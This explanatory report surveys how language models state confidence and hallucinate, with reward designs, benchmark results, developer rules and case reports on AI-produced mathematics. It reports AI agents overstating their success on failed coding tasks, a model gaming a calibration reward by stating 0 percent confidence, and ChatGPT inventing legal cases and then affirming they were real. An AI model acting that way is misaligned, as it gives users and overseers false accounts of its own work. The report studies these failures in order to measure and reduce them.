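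This comparison used a single 3-billion-parameter model, so the size and direction of the effect may differ in leading systems. Leading systems are also overconfident, however. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 estimate whether attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks had succeeded. For failed attempts, 62 percent of the estimates gave a 70 percent or higher chance of success, while for successful attempts only 11 percent gave a chance below 30 percent. The study tested coding agents and did not compare confidence with and without a tool.

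### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a right answer equally whether the model was sure or guessing. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A right answer at 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.81. (The Kalai rule from the theory section sets a threshold for answering, whereas this one scores the stated percentage.)

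If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states *p* as its confidence. The average penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*), so the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every penalty for bad calibration has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that reports 50 percent confidence in an answer with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could score 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0 percent confidence.

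Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the Brier penalty, then tested both versions on questions like those used in training and on other kinds.

| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA, right answers only** | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| **HotpotQA, with Brier penalty** | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
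| **Maths, right answers only** | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| **Maths, with Brier penalty** | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier penalty to the reward greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, though the expected calibration error (ECE) on other tests was still large, at above 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the HotpotQA model trained without the penalty to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

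Finlay and colleagues tested the same reward on different models. On their maths test, the 30B model's ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.029 and its accuracy hardly changed. But on GPQA, which was outside the training data, it scored 42.8 percent, compared with 59.9 percent for the version trained only on right answers. The 7B model showed no such loss.

The reward has a weak point at zero confidence, where right and wrong answers both earn exactly 0. A model that gets into the habit of stating 0 percent has nothing to gain from being right. Xuan and colleagues therefore designed an alternative for their search agents. A right answer earns

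1 + *β*₁ × (1 − (1 − *q*)²)

and a wrong one earns −*β*₂ × *q*², where *β*₁ and *β*₂ are positive constants. Every right answer then earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0.

| Accuracy (ECE in brackets) | Usual search reward | Brier penalty | Separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3B, Natural Questions** | 43.1% (0.528) | 22.3% (0.091) | 45.5% (0.303) |
| **7B, Natural Questions** | 61.1% (0.363) | 65.2% (0.221) | 69.3% (0.238) |
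| **3B, SimpleQA-verified** | 34.8% (0.610) | 21.2% (0.027) | 36.6% (0.192) |
| **7B, SimpleQA-verified** | 40.7% (0.441) | 24.4% (0.050) | 40.9% (0.150) |

The ordinary Brier penalty gave the best calibration in all four rows, but with a large loss of accuracy in three of them. For the 3B model, the ECE and the Brier score were identical to three decimal places on every test, as happens when a model states only 0 or 100 percent confidence. The model had apparently learned to give most of its answers 0 percent.

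The separated reward avoided that loss. When *β*₁ and *β*₂ are equal, it is the Damani reward with more weight on correctness. When they differ, stating the true probability no longer earns the most reward. A simpler change, reducing the Brier penalty to a third of its weight, gave the 3B model 44.5 percent accuracy on Natural Questions and an ECE of 0.307, close to the separated reward's results.

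Rewards can also fail when the model starts out stating almost the same confidence every time, which leaves training little variation to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first teaches the model to use a wider range of percentages, and reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks.

### Deciding when to check

Confidence can show which answers to check first. The third row of the first table has ten answers, five at 80 percent confidence and five at 40 percent. Checking only the five at 40 percent covers three of the four errors. If the model had stated 60 percent for all ten, its ECE would be just as good, but checking five at random would cover only two errors on average. Choosing which answers to check therefore depends on how well confidence ranks them by how likely they are to be correct, as in Zhang's gate for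 deciding when to revise.

Deciding how many answers to check also depends on calibration. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as having to run a check, and the check always catches and fixes errors, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5 percent. A model that reports 97 percent confidence but is right 60 percent of the time will skip checks it needs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking but needed adjustment before use as a probability.

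An agent's confidence early in a long task is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), tool-using agents stated an average confidence of 77 percent halfway through their tasks and 65 percent at the end, but succeeded only 31 percent of the time. The drop brought confidence closer to the actual success rate, but a rule that skipped checks when halfway confidence was above 70 percent would have let many failing runs continue.

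### Changing confidence after a check

How much a check should change confidence depends on how often it passes right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is 60 percent sure of a date, and a search confirms 90 percent of right dates but also 30 percent of wrong ones. If the search confirms the date, the probability that it is right rises to

(0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.82

If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 18 percent. Even if the model has no better date to offer, it should then express doubt or abstain.

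When a model approves almost all of its answers, its approval should raise confidence in them only slightly. In the Self-Refine experiment, ChatGPT approved 94 percent of its maths answers, though only about 75 percent were right. Even if it approved every right answer, only about 80 percent of the approved answers (75/94) were right. Its approval therefore justified raising confidence in an answer by at most about 5 percentage points.

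Finlay and colleagues measured changes in confidence by training models to state their confidence before thinking and again after answering. On tests outside the training data, the 7B model raised its confidence by 5.0 points on average when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are modest, as one would expect when a model thinks longer about facts but consults no new source.

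## Error rates of deployed systems that can search

Chatbots that can search the web usually show users a finished answer with links, not the model's first answer or its stated confidence. Researchers who test these chatbots therefore count how often the finished answers are wrong, or how often the links fail to support them.

Measured error rates for the same model can differ widely. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. According to the news site Aigazine, the model's system card (a document that a developer publishes about a new model) reports that it made incorrect claims 0.8 percent of the time. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, gave the same model a search engine and found an average hallucination rate of 38.2 percent. Most of this gap probably comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as an error.

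### Real citations and supported claims

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research findings and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model generates two follow-up questions in the user's role, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A judging system built on GPT-5-mini then picks out claims with citations, searches for each cited source and fetches its full text where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist as cited or does not support the claim. In one example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the right paper, but the paper says the answers should not change over time.

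The standard is strict. Under the instructions for legal questions, a citation fails if its year or page number is wrong, and partial support counts as no support, so a true statement can count as hallucinated. For programming, the judge reads the whole response and fails it if it contains even one package, import or function that does not exist.

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search.

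| Hallucination rate, without and with search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 44.8 → 33.0% | 84.0 → 29.6% | 85.6 → 29.2% | 25.7 → 29.0% | 60.0 → 30.2% |
| **GPT-5.2 Thinking** | 33.5 → 35.6% | 75.3 → 52.6% | 74.0 → 48.8% | 32.2 → 15.8% | 53.8 → 38.2% |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus, mostly because of large drops in research and medicine. Two of the eight rates rose, but only by 2.1 and 3.3 percentage points, which could be chance. The averages are hard to interpret because the programming column gives a share of responses, while the other three give shares of claims. With programming excluded, search lowers the average from 71.5 to 30.6 percent for Opus and from 60.9 to 45.7 percent for GPT-5.2.

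For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report faulty citations and unsupported content separately. With search, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty citation fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. These shares overlap because a claim with an invented source usually counts as unsupported too. Subtracting the share with faulty citations from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not fully support them.

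| Share of claims, research questions | Citation faulty | Citation sound, claim unsupported | Both sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.5, no search** | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| **Opus 4.5, search** | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| **GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search** | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| **GPT-5.2 Thinking, search** | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, nearly all of GPT-5.2's citations were sound, but almost half of its claims still went beyond their sources. Readers are less likely to notice this than an invented citation like those that have caught out lawyers in court. Looking up an invented case is enough to expose it, but a real paper on the right topic seems to support the claim until someone reads it.

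Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. They found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT cited more research papers, which they think likely explains the difference in unsupported content. If so, Opus may have done better partly because it chose sources it could read, rather than because it read them more carefully.

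The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with human raters on 97.0 percent of citations but 87.9 percent of content. The two raters agreed with each other on 93.5 and 92.5 percent, respectively. The judge also bases its verdict on roughly 1,500 words of retrieved text, so it may miss support elsewhere in a long paper. The figures for unsupported content are therefore less certain than those for faulty citations.

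The results for models with search cover only two model families. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned. They tested the models through the developers' APIs with default settings, and the consumer chat products may behave differently.

### Repeated errors and longer reasoning

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer is based on the whole conversation so far. On the research questions, the seven models they checked, all without search, repeated 3.7 to 20.5 percent of their incorrect first-turn references in later turns. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

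This fits the Chain-of-Verification experiment, in which Llama answered check questions better when it could not see its draft. But repeated references probably explain only part of the rise, especially for Opus. Follow-up questions tend to ask for more detail, which may make them harder. In the programming conversations, which narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function, hallucination rates fell instead. Researchers could separate these explanations by correcting the first answer before continuing the conversation and seeing whether later answers improve.

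Longer reasoning had mixed effects. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort on legal questions, again without search.

| Hallucination rate, legal questions | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | – | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2 improved a lot with some reasoning, but not steadily with more, and Opus hardly changed. DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse than its ordinary one across the four fields, with an error rate of 76.8 percent compared with 75.8. One possible reason is that models cite more sources when they reason longer, and each additional citation may be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at high effort.

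### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are answers that appear above the search results, with links to web pages. The startup Oumi tested them for The New York Times on SimpleQA's short factual questions, first in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85 to 91 percent. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. As a share of all answers, these correct but not fully supported answers rose from about 31 to 51 percent.

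| Share of all answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct and fully supported by the links** | 54% | 40% |
| **Correct but not fully supported** | 31% | 51% |
| **Wrong** | 15% | 9% |

The number of wrong answers fell by two fifths, but the number of answers a user could confirm by following the links also fell relative to the number of correct answers. An unsupported answer can still be correct because the model learned it in training or because the system used a page that it did not link. A link may also confirm only part of the answer. The test does not distinguish between these cases.

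Oumi used its own AI model, HallOumi, to check the answers. Checking thousands of answers requires some automation, but automated graders make mistakes, which could affect either trend. AI Overviews also vary between identical searches made seconds apart. This makes any single example hard to reproduce but has little effect on an average over 4,326 searches.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for. The first objection has some merit, since Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3 percent of SimpleQA is faulty. Errors in the answer key could therefore account for up to a third of the 9 percent of answers marked wrong. However, they are unlikely to explain why accuracy improved between the two rounds, and they do not explain why support got worse.

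The complaint that the questions are unrepresentative is a good reason not to apply the error rate to all Google searches. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed, and intended it for models without internet access. The Decoder calculates that a 9 percent error rate would mean millions of wrong answers every hour, but this assumes that AI Overviews fail as often on everyday searches as on questions chosen for their difficulty. The study also did not test whether people would have found more correct answers by reading the ordinary search results.

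### Where the search went wrong

Some of the wrong AI Overviews came from misreading a correct source. When asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the right website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

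The third example is a knowledge conflict. Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, citing a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Facebook was the second most common source overall, but it appeared with 5 percent of correct answers and 7 percent of incorrect ones, a difference too small for Facebook to explain most errors.

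Finding the right page may be the harder step for questions about the news. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI asked six models with search tools such questions. The models were weakest at finding relevant reports. A news question may depend on one recent article, while many pages can often answer a question about a museum or a river.

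False rumours are also hard to check by searching, because the pages that are easiest to find may repeat them. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including claims about wars and royal disputes. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims.

The failures before the correction was published are easier to understand, since the correct information may not yet have existed in a convenient form. The later failures show that a chatbot may not use a correction even after it is published. The model may not have searched, may have missed the article, or may have relied on another page. Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people, so its analysis shows that these failures happen but does not estimate how often chatbots get the news wrong.

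The HalluHard figures are similarly ambiguous, because an error rate for finished answers combines failures to find the right source with failures to read it correctly.

A log of the search queries and the text the model received would help to separate search errors from errors in how the model uses that text. Researchers could also give the model the correct page and repeat the question. For example, if a model gives the wrong date for the Battle of the Boyne after a search but the right date when given a good history of the battle, the search probably caused the error. If the date is still wrong, the problem lies in how the model reads the page or weighs it against its memory.

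### What a model does when it does not know

A product that can search may still answer some questions from memory, so it helps to know how models behave without searching. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. The models cannot search the web and may decline to answer.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30 therefore has a hallucination rate of 25 percent (10 out of 40). It is wrong on 10 percent of all questions and 14 percent of the questions it attempted.

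The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it can make a model sound worse than it is. On an earlier version of the test, The Decoder reported, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57 percent, and a hallucination rate of 86 percent. It therefore gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, not 86. The rate is still informative because it shows that GPT-5.5 rarely held back. Of the 43 questions per 100 that it did not get right, it declined to answer or gave a partial answer on only about 6. Claude Opus 4.7 had a much lower hallucination rate of 36 percent.

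In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68 percent, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, readers can estimate the remaining figures from the published ones.

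Fable's net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 70 percent. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 percent implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Fable therefore gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, since its net score was not among the top three. Its hallucination rate is very low because it often declines to answer when it doesn't know, rather than because it knows a lot.

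Declining to answer from memory is especially useful in a product with a search engine, because the system can look up the answer instead. But AA-Omniscience does not test searching, so a low hallucination rate on it does not show that a model will search well or report its sources accurately.

Models seem to be worse at recognising partial ignorance than complete ignorance. Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models tended to abstain on the invented items but guessed more often on the real, obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave a few traces in the training data, which make the model more likely to guess. A system that searches only when the model classifies a subject as unfamiliar may therefore skip some of the searches it needs most.

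### Hard tests and everyday questions

These definitions make the two figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking easier to reconcile. OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access look for incorrect claims. HalluHard's questions are harder, and a correct claim with the wrong citation could pass OpenAI's test but fail HalluHard's.

An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8 percent of claims were incorrect, but 5.8 percent of responses contained at least one major error. The rate per response is higher because a response usually contains several claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being wrong, a response with seven claims would contain an error about 5.5 percent of the time. The rate per response is more useful to someone who relies on a whole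 answer.

The subject of the questions can affect the error rate even more. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1 percent without browsing on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects. GPT-5 Thinking averaged 64.8 percent without search on HalluHard. Part of the gap comes from HalluHard's stricter definition of hallucination, but LongFact's subjects are much easier to find on the web.

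Questions about a famous battle should therefore produce fewer errors than the HalluHard rates suggest. The 0.8 percent is little reassurance to someone asking for the detailed findings of a little-known paper. OpenAI's prompts are closer to ordinary use, but the company was testing its own model. A more reliable estimate would require independent researchers to run a random sample of real questions through the finished product and have people check both the answers and the links.

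## Developers' rules and case reports

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on what their chatbots should do when they are unsure or when an official position looks mistaken.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how they should behave. It asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also says Claude should admit when it doesn't know something, convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and disagree with experts when it has good reason to.

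Anthropic also objects to deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". A hedge is therefore honest only if the model is unsure. For example, dating the Battle of the Boyne to "July 1690" is honest if the model can't recall the day, but evasive if it has learned the calendar history and omits the day to avoid an argument about the parades.

Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to help users reach their own conclusions, because Claude talks with so many people. Claude may still say that a claim is false. Together, these rules suggest that when Claude disagrees with an official body, it should give the official position, its own view and the evidence, so that the user can judge.

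OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It covers these matters in several rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules' titles from the February 2025 edition. A user can override "Assume an objective point of view" and "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" by asking. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, so the context of a conversation can override it without an explicit request.

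The first edition, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy tests do not distinguish between the last three.

In the February 2025 edition, OpenAI asked the model to describe the significant views on disputed questions fairly, especially those with support from reliable sources, and to acknowledge where the evidence is stronger. In a post on an earlier edition, OpenAI says it encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, as long as the model does not promote an agenda.

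The two companies' rules differ mainly in emphasis, and in many cases users would hardly notice the difference. Anthropic names official bodies and experts but explicitly allows Claude to reach a different conclusion from theirs. OpenAI concentrates on presenting other people's views fairly. If a health agency's advice looked out of date, Claude should say so and explain why, while a model following OpenAI's rules might first present the range of well-supported views and then say which has the best evidence.

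### Deferring to consensus or following the evidence

An expert body has usually weighed more evidence than a model can recall or find in a few searches. If that makes the expert body more accurate than the model, it is more likely to be right when the two disagree. Models tend to be overconfident in their mistakes, so a model may often treat a poor reason to disagree as a "good reason". A model that serves millions of people can also repeat the same mistake to all of them.

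But official positions can be wrong or out of date. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later acknowledged that the virus does spread through the air. A model that always deferred to the WHO would have repeated the error until the WHO corrected it. Its agreement would also have given users no further reason to trust the WHO's position, since it would have agreed regardless of the evidence.

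The best policy is to treat an official position as evidence, weighted by how recent it is and by the body's record on similar questions. A well-calibrated model would then agree with the experts most of the time. When it disagrees, it should be able to cite a specific reason, such as a newer trial or an error in a calculation. General doubt is not enough, because the experiments on self-critique show that a prompt can easily produce it.

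These rules show what the companies intend, but they are not evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI has collected difficult prompts to test how well its models follow the Model Spec. In the experiments with false documents, models often did not mention the contradiction.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

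In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website.

Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a published solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that solved the problems, some of which he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

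The solutions were real, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the mistake. A person made the false claim about who had solved the problems, without checking whether they were still unsolved. Looking at where the solutions came from would have shown that other people had published them, and a message to Bloom would have clarified what his label meant. The search itself was a small success, because GPT-5 found papers that the specialist who maintains the list did not know about.

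Correctness and novelty need separate checks because a proof can be correct without being new. A proof checker can test whthe proof is valid, but checking whether it is new requires a search of earlier work, which can never be complete.

The same problem came up with a later set of results from OpenAI's Astra model, in a paper of nearly 250 pages. OpenAI said in its first press release that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts who read the paper found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. This doesn't affect the validity of the proofs, but it means that less of the work was the model's own than it first appeared.

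### The court cases that did not exist

The legal citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, were invented, unlike the papers in the Erdős episode, which were real but which people misdescribed.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting court filing cited several decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases.

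Schwartz had tried to check *Varghese* by asking ChatGPT whether it was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the cases were available in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. This was self-critique with no new information, so the answer was very weak evidence. Searching either database for the case name would have taken a minute and exposed the error. In June 2023, the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

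The case shows that a chatbot can invent a legal decision and then claim it is real, but not how often this happens. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI systems. A complete count of these decisions would still not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The database also leaves out inventions that no one noticed and those that a lawyer caught before filing. A rise in the number of decisions could result from more errors, more use of AI or greater suspicion among judges.

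### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million award. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

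OpenAI answers that a smooth flow can break down. In its theorem, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it within a limited region for a limited time. The fluid's energy stays finite, but its maximum speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the theorem covers the two versions of the prize problem that allow an outside force. A proof of either would answer the prize question but not show whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

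Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have written a more readable account of the proof. The first part, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, constructs a swirling flow that collapses towards a point. This flow almost satisfies the equations, but some momentum is unaccounted for. In the second part, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, add rapidly oscillating pulses that carry the missing momentum. Each round of corrections leaves smaller errors, and what remains at the end is smooth enough to count as the outside force. The maximum speed at a time *t* close to 1 is then at least

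*c* × (1 − *t*)^(−(1 + *δ*)/2)

where *c* is a positive constant and *δ* is a small positive number below 1/200. Whenever the time left before the breakdown shrinks by a factor of 100, this lower bound grows slightly more than tenfold.

OpenAI also published a version of the proof that Lean accepts, but the written paper may contain a different argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they do not match.

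A school-level example from their paper shows how this can happen. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 this gives −1 and the original gives 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in its Lean version, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but Lean's acceptance does not show that the original argument was correct.

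In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate bounds the size of a solution and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result. This difference is probably harmless to the main theorem, because the functions involved are smooth and so have derivatives of every order. A more serious mismatch occurs in an estimate involving pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

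Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, which follows from the mismatches. They don't claim that the proof is wrong. They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so mathematicians can still compare one paper with one program.

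There is much better evidence that the theorem is true than that every step of the paper is correct. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript.

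Lei and Ren's work is the best sign so far that experts can follow the written argument. They call OpenAI's result a major advance and claim no original mathematical contribution, but they replaced part of the construction with a clearer model and simplified some of the later corrections. However, their two papers are preprints, and because the papers follow OpenAI's approach, they could repeat a subtle mistake in it.

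The Clay Mathematics Institute could not award its prize before the autumn of 2028 in any case, because it requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem. They allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Settling this would take records of what the model was given and when, which Lean doesn't provide.

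### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the problems and special cases for another 27 percent. About 42 percent of the main results came with complete proofs in Lean.

One of the most striking results, about the Riemann zeta function, does have a formal proof. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's 199-page paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier work could rule out only a thin sliver of that region. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for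 error in translating the claim into Lean. Leech and colleagues also link to a separate check of the proof by someone outside OpenAI.

The claim about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers is less secure. The manuscript gives a 62-page argument that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other new results from the same release, which no one had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release. A mistake in either result could invalidate the argument even if the 62 pages contain none.

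OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts that failed in the same way. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Mint, OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

Together, these withdrawals and revisions affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent. The true error rate could be much higher, because these are only the faults people found early, and few specialists can have read most of the papers closely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

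The papers are often hard to read. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other authors better. Specialists are less likely to find a mistake in a proof they can't follow, though the proof may still be right. Leech and colleagues note that even for the results with Lean proofs, no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

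Press coverage of the release also contains a knowledge conflict. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's mathematical advisory group confirmed the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group has not endorsed them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that the group's role was to advise on how to release the work, which makes the International Business Times account more plausible. A chatbot that read only the Engadget article would tell users, citing a real source, that independent experts had confirmed hundreds of proofs.

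The number of problems the model attempted is more informative than a list of its successes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the published groups of results make up roughly 9 percent. OpenAI released only the results it considered significant, so the model may also have solved some minor problems among the rest.

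To judge how well the model checks its own work, outsiders would still need to know what happened in the failed attempts. A model that reported failure 3,600 times would be far better at checking its proofs than one that wrote 3,600 convincing but false ones. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model did not solve.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture (about the space needed to turn a thin needle) in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumed limit on how fast algorithms can be. For the third, OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. This is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. But Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the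 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians cannot check it yet.
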